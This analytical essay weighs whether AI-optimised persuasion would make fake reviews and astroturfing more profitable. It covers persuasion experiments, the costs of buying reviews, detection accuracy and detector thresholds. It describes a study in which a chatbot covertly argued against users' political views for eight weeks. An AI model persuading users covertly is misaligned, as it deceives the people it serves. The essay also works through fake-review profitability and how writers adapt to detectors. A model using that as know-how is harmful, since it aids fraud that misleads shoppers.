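Unlike a chatbot's messages, a review can't be tailored to a reader's replies. To measure how much this matters, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of holding a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, differences of 2.9 and 3.6 points. Those figures imply that reading a static message still moved opinion by about 7 points, about a third less than conversation did.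 Shopping experiments also show how persuasive conversation can be. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to a chatbot that promoted it, compared with 22.4% when a search engine gave sponsored books better placement.

Conversation also gives optimisation more chances to work. The political conversations averaged seven turns, and at each turn the reward model selected a new reply to what the participant had just said. A review is selected only once and has to suit every reader.

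Length is another difference. In the 2026 experiments, AI systems not specially optimised for persuasion outperformed ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Much of the AI's advantage over experts therefore came from how much information it could deliver, and a short review has little room for information.

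Even with short messages, the AI was about twice as persuasive as ordinary online workers, who moved opinion by 4.7 points. Those workers are probably a better stand-in for people who write paid reviews than world-champion debaters are. This supports the suspicion that most of the improvement over hired writers comes from ordinary language models, without any reward optimisation. The comparison still favours the AI, because six short messages contain more text than most reviews.

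If moving from conversation to static text shrinks the gain from a reward model in the same proportion as it shrinks persuasion overall, the gain falls roughly from 0.63 points to about 0.4 for heavily trained models, and from 3 points to about 2 for the small Llama model. These are shifts on a 100-point scale of political opinion among people paid to read 200 words. Shoppers skim, so the estimates could be too high. They could also be too low, since a reward model trained on static messages might be better at choosing them than one trained on conversations.

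Passing remarks have much weaker effects than messages people are paid to read. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Measured as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, opinion moved by about 1 percentage point in response to the covert arguments and 21 in response to the open conversation. The 1-point shift is indistinguishable from zero, but a more sensitive three-question measure detected a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

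The covert effect was smaller partly because 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. This explanation applies better to political comments, which many people scroll past, than to reviews, because shoppers who open a product page are looking for opinions about the product. Even among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Covert conversations had a median of 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, around the length of a short review, compared with 212 in open ones. Velez and colleagues did not train the chatbot for persuasion, so optimisation might have raised the covert effect somewhat.

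The effects of persuasion also fade, which matters more for politics than for shopping because a review only has to work until the shopper pays. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign to change a vote next autumn therefore has to keep going or post close to voting day.

Astroturfing campaigns rely on repeating their case over time. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, users whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. This is reason to doubt that repeating a case adds much, but all the arguments came from one chatbot. Astroturfing works partly by making a view look widely held, and a reader who sees forty apparently independent people agree may respond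 more to the number of people than to what they wrote. If so, making each comment slightly more persuasive would add little to a campaign that could already produce forty of them.

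## What a fake opinion costs and what it earns

Even a small gain in persuasiveness could be worth paying for if each post earned enough. The second premise of the flood argument therefore depends on the whole budget of a fake post, and most of that budget has nothing to do with wording. For a single post,

expected profit = survival rate × value − writing − account − purchase − expected penalty

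Value is the extra profit the seller makes if the post stays visible long enough to influence readers. The account cost covers the account and anyone paid to post from it. The purchase cost is what the seller loses by refunding a buyer of its own product so that the review comes from a verified customer. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. An operator who trains a model for the job must also subtract the training cost divided by the number of posts. The seller pays these costs whether or not the post survives.

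### Two invented sellers

The figures in this table are invented, and they leave out penalties and training. One business sells kettles on a marketplace where a convincing review requires a purchase. The other is a café listed on an open site, where anyone with an account can post a review.

| | Kettle (needs a purchase) | Café (open site) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a surviving post | $60 | $10 |
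| Survival rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing, by a person | $2 | $2 |
| Account | $1 | $1 |
| Purchase | $25 | none |
| **Profit per post** | **$2.00** | **$2.00** |
| Profit with writing at $0.01 | $3.99 | $3.99 |
| Writing at $0.01 and 10% more value | $6.99 | $4.49 |
| Writing at $0.01, survival 0.4 | −$2.01 | $2.99 |
| Writing at $0.01, survival 0.2 | −$14.01 | $0.99 |

Cheap writing adds $1.99 to the profit in both cases, but it lowers the share of posts that must survive to break even much more for the café than for the kettle seller. The kettle seller still pays $25 for the purchase, which is now 96% of the cost of a post, so the break-even share falls only from 47% to 43%. The café's main remaining cost is the account, and its break-even share falls from 30% to about 10%.

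A 10% gain in value is worth $3.00 per post to the kettle seller and only $0.50 to the café. Better wording pays most when posts are expensive, but a seller also loses the most money when those posts are removed. Each percentage point of survival is worth $0.60 to the kettle seller, so at a survival rate of 0.4 the profit is only $0.39, even with the 10% gain.

### Refunds and brokers

Real Amazon sellers face costs much like the kettle seller's. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, and followed about 1,500 of the products on offer. On an average day in 2020 they found 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members and 568 review requests per group. Sellers refunded five-star reviewers through PayPal and added a commission, averaging $6.24, for only about 15% of products.

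That commission averages less than a dollar across all the products. A language model could write the review, but the seller would still need someone to buy the product from a credible account, and the refund is what attracts that person. He et al. found that sellers wanted reviewers with US accounts and a history of reviews.

They also worked out how many extra sales one fake review must bring in to pay for itself. The seller refunds the price, the sales tax and the payment fee, and gets back the price minus Amazon's commission. The seller therefore loses the tax, both fees and the cost of making the product. Each genuine sale earns the seller's margin minus Amazon's commission. Dividing the loss by the earnings gives

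break-even sales = (1 − m + t + f + c) / (m − c)

where m is the share of the price left after production costs, t is sales tax (6.56%), f is the payment fee (2.9%) and c is Amazon's commission (8% in some categories and 15% in most others). The price cancels out. A $25 product that costs $15 to make needs 2.4 extra sales at the lower commission, while one that costs $20 to make needs 8.1. The formula favours sellers of cheaply made goods, who keep more of each sale and lose less on each refund. With a margin of about 63%, a single extra sale is enough.

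The formula does not account for removed reviews. If only half the reviews survive, each remaining one must bring in twice as many sales, which is 4.8 and 16.2 in the two examples. At the sample's average price of $33 and a 40% margin, a review costs the seller about $26 and an extra sale earns nearly $11. The invented value of $60 for the kettle therefore equals between five and six extra sales per surviving review.

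The same costs and benefits explain why He and colleagues expected few fake attacks on competitors' products. The attacker would have to pay the competitor's full price, and the benefit would be spread over every rival. On an open site, however, a fake attack costs no more than fake praise.

Some sellers recruit reviewers through brokers. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) describes chains of intermediaries across several countries, who earn a commission from the seller for each five-star review they obtain. Which?'s *How a thriving fake review industry is gaming Amazon Marketplace* describes sites where members browse the day's free products. One site offered headphones that normally cost £35 and had 21,670 Amazon ratings averaging 4.4 stars. According to Consumers Council's *Fake online reviews for sale*, the German company AMZ Tigers quoted Which? investigators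 15 euros for a single review.

Singapore's competition and consumer commission found that one man had supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including hair studios and funeral services, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). He used AI to write the reviews and sold them in packages for $139 to $219, presumably in Singapore dollars. Clients could edit the drafts and follow their orders on a dashboard. Although the writing cost him almost nothing, he still recruited people on Telegram and paid them to post the reviews.

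He also promised to replace reviews that platforms removed, up to 30% of the number bought. This moved part of the risk of removal from the client to the broker. If platforms removed half of a client's hundred reviews and half of the 30 replacements, 65 would remain. Such a guarantee costs less to honour when reviews are cheap to write, but the broker still has to pay someone to post each replacement.

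### The price of an account

New accounts are cheap. Many sites text a one-time code to a phone number before they activate an account, and dealers rent out numbers to receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced an index of the daily price of such verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* traces the supply to "SIM farms", which mass-produce fake accounts.

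Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 12 cents for Amazon. Telegram and WhatsApp, where other users can see the phone number, cost 89 cents and $1.02. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

These prices, however, cover passing only one check. An Amazon account that cost 12 cents to verify has no purchases or past reviews, so it is a poor substitute for the established accounts that sellers look for. The café's account cost, an invented $1, is several times the price of a verification because new accounts often don't last and someone has to run them. If a platform made usable accounts cost $5, the café would lose a cent on every post at a survival rate of 0.5, and free writing could not make up the loss.

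Political astroturfing has costs like the café's, because commenting on a new law requires no proof of purchase. Its value is harder to express in dollars, but demand responds to politics. Bluewin reports that verification prices rise ahead of national elections. Even so, a campaign could verify a thousand accounts on X for around $100, so the price is unlikely to stop anyone with a budget.

### How much fake reviews raise sales

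In the weeks after sellers in the Facebook groups began recruiting reviewers, their products' weekly reviews roughly doubled from five or six, and the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. This rise may not be a return on the fake reviews, because some of those sales were the reviewers' own refunded purchases, which at five or six extra reviews a week could account for all of it. Many sellers were also cutting prices and buying more advertising.

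He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 to separate the effect of fake reviews from that of the reviewers' purchases. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around that time, so they gained little from the fake reviews they sought. The researchers compared these products with about 1,300 whose sellers recruited at other times. Since reviewers presumably bought the products in both groups, the comparison should largely cancel out the effect of their purchases.

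Products that kept their reviews had a sales rank number about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval about 14% to 45%), and a lower number means higher sales. The paper reports this difference as 45.5%, which is how much higher the rank number was for products that lost their reviews. The deletion coincided with the start of the pandemic, which could have disturbed sales, but the effect disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if the deletion had happened four weeks earlier or later. This is good evidence that fake reviews sell products, though a change in rank does not translate directly into dollars.

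Sales declined once the seller stopped recruiting reviewers, so the seller had to keep buying reviews to maintain the gains. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared, when they had already had most of their effect. A review can therefore count as a survivor in the profit formula even if the platform later removes it.

Much of the benefit seems to come from ratings and rankings, which don't depend on how reviews are worded. The products moved up in Amazon's search results and stayed there for at least two months after recruiting ended. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) found that manipulated reviews in Apple's App Store raised an app's sales ranking within a week, even when the reviews were negative. Negative reviews are unlikely to persuade people to buy an app, so the number of reviews may matter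 more than their content. Another possible explanation is that rivals might post negative reviews of apps that are already climbing.

Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) separated the effect of a restaurant's star average from that of its review text. Yelp rounded each average to the nearest half-star, so restaurants with almost identical reviews could display different ratings. The paper compared restaurants on either side of the rounding points and found the 5–9% revenue gain per star that Yao and colleagues cite. The effect appeared only in independent restaurants, not in chains, whose customers already know what to expect.

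Because displayed ratings are rounded, some fake reviews are worth much more than others. A café with 40 reviews averaging 3.2 stars displays 3 stars, and two fake five-star reviews are enough to raise the displayed rating to 3.5. If half a star has half the effect of a full one, a café with annual revenue of $500,000 would gain $12,500 to $22,500 a year. A café with 400 reviews and the same average would need twelve fakes. Most fake reviews do not push a business over a rounding point and so earn much less, which makes the invented café's $10 a plausible average.

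### What better wording adds to the profit

If stars and rankings provide much of a review's value, making the text 10% more persuasive raises the total value by much less than 10%. Nobody has measured the share that depends on wording. If it is a quarter, and optimisation improves the text's effect by 6.7%, the relative gain in clicks in Meta's advertising trial, total value rises by about 1.7%. That is worth 50 cents per post to the kettle seller and 8 cents to the café, compared with the $1.99 that each saves by using an ordinary language model to write the post.

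The kettle seller would lose the 50 cents if the optimised text lowered the survival rate by even one percentage point, which could easily happen if optimisation pushed many reviews towards the same phrases. But a reward that counted survival as well as persuasion might make posts last longer.

Training costs reduce the return further. If training cost $2,000, another invented figure, an operator would need about 4,000 kettle reviews or 24,000 café reviews to recover it. The average 23-day campaign in the Amazon study, at five or six extra reviews a week, would produce only about 18 reviews, and better wording would add $9 to their combined profit. A broker with 100 clients would need 40 kettle reviews per client, which is more realistic. Simulated readers would make training cheaper. However, in the political experiments, a plain instruction to use more facts did about as well as a reward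 model, and such an instruction costs nothing.

Premise 2 is therefore at most weakly true. Language models make fake opinions more profitable, especially on open sites, but mostly by making them cheaper to write, which does not require reward optimisation. Optimisation could matter more for a new product with few reviews, where shoppers may read every one, or for expensive goods, where one extra sale is worth hundreds of dollars.

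### Harm to buyers and the risk of backfire

Fake reviews could in theory help buyers. A good new product with no reviews may never get its first customers, and a few bought reviews could advertise it. In a model by the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas, cited by He and colleagues, high-quality sellers buy the most fake reviews, which makes ratings more informative. This result holds only if each further rise in rating increases demand by more than the last, which is plausible when search rankings favour the top-rated products.

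The Amazon evidence points the other way. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings fell below their starting level, and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Some of those buyers may have been trying to correct an inflated average, so the ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. But they do not look like the ratings of good products that only lacked early reviews. Few of the products lacked them anyway, as the median product already had 45 reviews and only 94 of about 1,500 sellers' products were promoted with fakes in their first month.

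In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues report an experiment in which 10,000 people in the UK chose among five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon, with incentives to choose as they would in a real shop. Fake reviews led more people to choose worse products, at an estimated cost of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. The loss would be smaller in a real market if the worse products were also cheaper, or if shoppers consulted other sources.

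Disappointed buyers can also hurt the seller. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports a George Mason University study suggesting that businesses can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust by using fake praise. The profit formula should therefore also subtract the chance that a post exposes the seller, multiplied by the business lost as a result. With cheap writing, both invented sellers make $3.99 per post. A one-in-a-hundred chance of exposure would wipe that out if exposure cost $399. A café with regular customers could easily lose that much, but a marketplace seller who can drop a listing and start another has less to fear. Almost none of the sellers in the Amazon study were well-known brands, which fits this reasoning, although brands may buy reviews through more private channels.

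More persuasive fake reviews could be more likely to backfire if the product is poor, because each extra buyer they attract may leave a one-star review.

### When every seller fakes

If every kettle seller buys enough fake reviews to raise its average by 0.3 stars, and shoppers learn to subtract 0.3 stars from what they see, nobody is fooled and no seller gains. But a seller who stops buying them now looks 0.3 stars worse than it is. Honest sellers face this penalty from the start, and Osborne warns that it tempts them to buy fake reviews too. A uniform discount does not reduce the incentive to fake, because one more five-star review still raises a seller's rating relative to its rivals'.

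The incentive weakens only when shoppers rely less on ratings in general, so that half a star no longer changes what they buy. At a survival rate of 0.5 and with cheap writing, the kettle seller breaks even when a surviving review is worth $52, so faking becomes unprofitable if distrust cuts that review's value by just over 13%. The café breaks even at about $2, which would require an 80% fall. A flood of fakes could therefore limit itself on a marketplace where reviews require purchases, but on an open site it could continue until the reviews were nearly worthless to readers. However, search rankings that count stars may keep rewarding fakes after shoppers have stopped believing them.

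Shoppers do not seem close to that level of distrust. The University of South Florida (2025) describes five experiments in which people sorted reviews into real and fake, and attributes their judgements to "truth bias", the tendency to believe a statement unless there is strong evidence against it. Akesson and colleagues found that fake reviews had less effect on people who distrust reviews but more effect on people who shop online more often, so experience alone apparently does not teach people to discount fakes.

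Teaching shoppers directly may work better. An educational intervention in the same experiment reduced the loss by 44%, which would bring it down from 12 cents per dollar to about 7. Osborne, however, considers awareness campaigns largely ineffective against fake reviews. Both can be true if advice helps people who have just received it but a public campaign reaches few shoppers at the moment they choose. Advice that relies on clumsy wording as a warning sign might also help less against AI-written reviews.

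General distrust also does harm, because it makes people ignore honest reviews as well. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated the harm from both deception and distrust by combining data on Amazon products whose sellers bought fake reviews with a survey of shoppers' beliefs about how common fakes were. They then simulated the market with different levels of deception and distrust. Most of the loss to consumers came from deception, which led them to buy worse products. Distrust also caused bad purchases, but stronger price competition offset most of the harm, presumably because sellers could no longer charge as much for high ratings.

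In the simulations, sales also moved from honest sellers to dishonest ones, and Amazon itself ended up worse off. These results depend on a model of how shoppers form beliefs. Lower prices do not help an honest newcomer who needs people to trust its first good reviews, and deleting fakes may not restore that trust. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the study suggests that regulation alone may not undo the damage while shoppers remain suspicious of ratings in general.

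## How well readers and software recognise machine-written reviews

A platform can always check a written review's wording for signs that it is fake, but the third premise of the flood argument is that text detectors fail against optimised reviews. Judging that premise requires knowing how well people and software recognise machine-written reviews when nobody has adapted the text to evade a detector. People do badly, while the best software does well, but mostly on texts longer than the reviews customers usually write.

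### Readers and the distrust of praise

Meng and colleagues showed 288 adults in the UK 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and half came from ChatGPT o1, which the researchers had told to write like ordinary customers. Participants' overall accuracy was 50.8%, but they tended to assume reviews were real, recognising 65.8% of the real reviews and only 35.8% of the fakes. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and the more confident participants were no more accurate.

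Many of the mistakes came from people's tendency to call highly rated reviews fake, whether they were or not. They caught more of the highly rated fakes (a correlation of 0.75 between a fake's rating and the share of people who spotted it) but also rejected more of the highly rated real reviews (a correlation of −0.72 between rating and accuracy). This distrust of praise gives shoppers some protection against sellers who promote themselves, but it also makes honest five-star reviews somewhat less credible and leaves shoppers exposed to fake complaints that sellers post about competitors. The correlations come from only 25 reviews of each kind in one product category, so they could be quite different in another sample.

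Other experiments have found similar accuracy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions were machine-written and were right 50–52% of the time. It also cites a study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. However, people who use language models daily for writing recognise machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Familiarity with language models made no difference in Meng and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a review of a few dozen words contains too few of the patterns that experienced users look for.

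### How text detectors work

Stylometry uses software to measure features of writing style, such as word choice, punctuation, variation in sentence length, and function words like "the", "of" and "but", which writers choose mostly without thinking and which depend little on the subject. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach compared 78,724 machine-written reviews of businesses and services with human reviews from before 2018 on 200 linguistic features. The machine-written reviews had a more varied vocabulary, more punctuation and more different adjectives. Variety of vocabulary differed most, by about 1.7 standard deviations. That is a large difference, but if both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off on this feature alone would still misjudge about 20% of reviews, so detectors combine many features.

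A second approach measures how predictable the words are. A language model tends to assign higher probabilities to the word fragments, or tokens, in machine-written text than to those in human writing. The simplest detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities and flags a text if the average is high. Binoculars, which is better known, compares the probabilities from two related models, which partly corrects for unusual subject matter. Neither detector needs training on examples of machine-written text.

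Developers train a classifier by showing a neural network many texts of known origin and adjusting its weights until it separates the human ones from the machine-written ones. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes an additional step for Pangram, a commercial detector. Its developers look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as machine-written, have a language model write a counterpart to each, and train the classifier on both. Because the two texts resemble each other in subject and length, the classifier has to rely on differences in the writing.

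### Scores, thresholds and errors

All these detectors give a text a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate (here, the share of machine-written texts flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of human-written texts flagged).

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless in practice. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the vocabulary feature has an AUROC of about 0.88, but if a platform sets the threshold so that only 0.5% of human reviews score above it, the feature catches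 just 18% of the machine-written ones.

Detector scores are also easy to misread. "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that a machine wrote the text, the probability that the writer used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written (Schnell, 2026, *Who Wrote This?*). Pangram's confidence label (high, medium or low) is not a calibrated probability, according to Pangram's own documentation as reported in eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*.

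### Chatbots and trained classifiers

Meng and colleagues also had seven general-purpose language models classify their 50 reviews as real or fake. The models' accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%. Most labelled nearly every review real, Grok-3 labelled all of them real, and ChatGPT o1 identified only about 1% of the fakes it had written. The models tended to label long reviews as real, which improved their accuracy on real reviews but reduced it on fakes.

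Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four automated detectors. Three were commercial products, and the fourth was an open RoBERTa network trained on the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The test texts included 200 Amazon reviews from before 2020, averaging 80 words, and matching reviews written by four language models in use in 2025.

| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged | Machine-written reviews missed |
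|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 1.7% | 0–1.6% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5.0% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 30.6% | 25.5–51.0% |

Meng and colleagues conclude that machines cannot tell fake reviews from real ones, which seems to contradict this table. But they asked chatbots for an opinion, while Jabarian and Imas used software built for the task. The machine-written reviews in Jabarian and Imas's study may also have been easier to spot, because they read at a US school grade of roughly 10 to 14, compared with 7 for the human originals. Neither study tested both chatbots and purpose-built software, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the detection method and how much from the reviews. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) call the evidence mixed in their survey of this literature, *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, partly because studies use different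 data and labels and often rely on reviews that researchers generated themselves.

The open detector probably failed because of its training data. Schäfer and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa design on recent machine-written reviews and tested it on reviews of 20 to 100 words by three models not represented in its training data. It scored above 99% on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, but only 30–41% on Reddit posts, news and film reviews. A platform that trains a classifier on its own reviews may therefore do well with modest software, while a detector bought for another purpose could fail badly.

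General-purpose models have also improved a great deal since Meng and colleagues' test. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked 72 language models whether a person or a machine had written each of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. The chatbots' failure in 2025 therefore reflected the limits of the models of the time. It is less certain whether today's models can judge reviews, because these documents averaged 751 words and included no product reviews. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram.

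### How far to trust the low error rates

Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same texts on which they then measured its errors. For Pangram on Amazon reviews, the best threshold was 0.0077 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a review could count as machine-written with a score below 0.01. A platform would not know in advance to set the threshold there.

At a more conventional threshold of 0.5, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the study's 1,992 human passages but missed more of the machine-written ones. The study gives this miss rate only for all types of text together (1.3–2.7%), and half of the passages were excerpts from novels, which Pangram classified almost perfectly. Machine-written Amazon reviews scored 0.91 to 0.96 higher on average than human ones, and restaurant reviews 0.80 to 0.89 higher. If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, these averages give a rough estimate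 that Pangram missed about 4–9% of the machine-written Amazon reviews and 11–20% of the restaurant reviews. The same calculation for every type of text accounts for nearly all the misses the study reports, so the estimate is probably close.

The false positive rate of 0.5% is also uncertain, because it is based on a single error in 200 reviews. The true rate could be between almost zero and nearly 3%.

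Pangram itself reports far lower false positive rates. According to eesel AI's summary, the technical report on Pangram 4 gives a rate of 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000, on a million English web texts. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives rates of 0.004% for English product reviews, 0.008% for Spanish and 0.015% for Japanese. The company measured these rates itself, and Jabarian and Imas's 200 human Amazon reviews are far too few to confirm an error rate of one in 25,000.

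A detector with a low average error rate can still be wrong often about some groups of writers. Schnell recounts a study in which seven older detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors may have largely fixed this, but a platform with customers around the world would need to check its detector's error rate for non-native speakers separately.

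On ordinary text, detectors miss machine writing more often than they wrongly flag human writing. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram 3.2 shortly after OpenAI released GPT 5.4. The detector labelled 66% of the new model's scientific abstracts fully human, although nobody had tried to disguise them. It made no mistakes on the human abstracts, and a version released in May 2026 recognised GPT 5.4's abstracts much better. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that this later version flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 26–45% of abstracts rewritten by language models, depending on the field. A detection rate can therefore be badly out of date within a month if a new model is released and the detector has not yet been retrained.

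### Short reviews

The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged 30 words, and only 10% had more than 60. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum of 75 words for that version of the detector, which would exclude more than nine in ten of these reviews. Pangram (2025) explained an earlier minimum of 50 words with the example of "delve", which was nearly 15 times more common in AI writing than in human writing. Anyone might use the word once, so a detector needs more context.

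Jabarian and Imas did obtain scores for reviews of under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human Amazon reviews and missed at most 1.5% of the machine-written ones. Those are good results for such short texts, but only about 67 of the human Amazon reviews were that short, so 1.9% is roughly one review.

Detectors based on predictability have a harder time, for a reason that Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out mathematically. Such a detector averages evidence over the tokens in a text, and averages over few tokens vary more by chance. Suppose the operator sets a threshold on texts of m tokens to produce a chosen false positive rate. On texts of n tokens, the rate becomes

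1 − Φ(z × √(n/m))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the point on that curve that gives the chosen rate when n equals m. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would flag 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

The formula assumes that human text is equally predictable at every length. This is true of Binoculars scores but not of the simple average of log-probabilities, because a language model predicts the opening words of a text less accurately. With Binoculars, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 29% at 10 tokens. With the log-probability detector, the same procedure flagged only 1% of human texts at 10 tokens, but it missed even more machine-written ones.

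Setting a separate threshold for each text length keeps false positives at the chosen rate, but it does not make up for how little evidence a short text contains. At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars caught 22% of machine-written texts at 50 tokens, 29% at 100 and 59% at 200. The test used Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, along with machine versions written by two small open models. Janga and Zhan estimate that the simple log-probability detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%, many times the length of an ordinary review.

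Trained classifiers seem to lose less accuracy on short texts than zero-shot detectors do. In *SPADE* (2026), a trained detector had an AUROC of 0.98 on 75-token passages, compared with 0.79 for Binoculars. The passages were not reviews, and an AUROC of 0.98 does not guarantee a high detection rate at a very low false positive rate.

Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector not judge texts of any length at which it catches too few fakes. This would keep many honest reviewers from being wrongly flagged, but it would also leave most of a platform's reviews unjudged.

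### One million reviews

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the reviews it flags, because genuine customers write most reviews. Suppose a platform receives a million reviews and machines wrote 5% of them, or 50,000. A detector with a 0.5% false positive rate would wrongly flag 4,750 of the other 950,000. If it caught 90% of the machine-written reviews, it would also correctly flag 45,000, and about nine in ten flags would be right. If the writers adapted so well that it caught only 2.4%, it would correctly flag 1,200, and about four in five flags would be wrong.

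| Detection rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 45,000 | 4,750 | 90% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 45,000 | 18,050 | 71% |
| 2.4% | 0.5% | 1,200 | 4,750 | 20% |
| 2.4% | 0.004% | 1,200 | 38 | 97% |

If 5% of reviews are machine-written, a detector that catches 2.4% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of human reviews would classify about 94.6% of all reviews correctly, because it leaves nearly all the human ones alone. Software that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector is useful.

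When 5% of reviews are machine-written, most of a detector's flags are right only if its detection rate is more than 19 times its false positive rate. The required ratio rises as machine-written reviews become rarer. If they made up only 1% of reviews, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.5% false positive rate would correctly flag 9,000 of every million reviews and wrongly flag 4,950.

The last row uses Pangram's own false positive rate for English product reviews. If that rate is correct, a platform could act on nearly every flag even when the detector catches few machine-written reviews, though 48,800 of them would stay up. The second row uses Jabarian and Imas's figure of 1.9% for Amazon reviews of under 50 words. A platform deciding whether to delete reviews automatically therefore needs to know the detector's false positive rate on reviews of the length its customers write,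 and public tests have measured this on only a handful of texts.

### Machine-written reviews and fake reviews

These calculations count a flag as right if a machine wrote the review, even if the review is honest. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 machine-written reviews come from real customers who had a chatbot tidy their English, and paid writers produced another 60,000 fakes by hand. A perfect text detector would flag exactly the 50,000 machine-written reviews. It would find only 30,000 of the 90,000 fakes, and 40% of the reviews it flagged would be honest. These proportions are invented, but no improvement in the software could remove either kind of error.

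Newer detectors can distinguish some forms of AI use. Desai and colleagues asked language models to judge separately who had written a text and who had supplied its ideas. When a machine had written or polished a text from a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person 99% of the time. If this worked on short reviews, it could help a platform avoid flagging customers who used a chatbot only for the wording. But a paid reviewer can invent a hotel stay and have a chatbot write it up, and the ideas in that fake review would also come from a person.

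## Text detection when the writer adapts to the detector

The best text detectors make few errors on ordinary machine-written text, but a seller whose reviews keep disappearing has a reason to change the wording. Premise 3 of the flood argument is that detectors then fail. A 2023 theorem suggests that they must fail once machines write enough like people. According to a reply from the same year, detectors can still work if they are given enough text from the same writer.

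### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two sources give each text. It is 0 if people and machines write the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

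In the kettle example, suppose customers write the flat review 50% of the time, the measured one 40% and the gushing one 10%. The base model's figures were 70%, 25% and 5%. The differences are 20, 15 and 5 points, and TV is half their sum, or 0.20. The best simple rule is to flag every flat review, which catches 70% of the machine's reviews and wrongly flags 50% of the customers'. The gap between those rates is also 0.20, because TV is the largest gap any rule can achieve.

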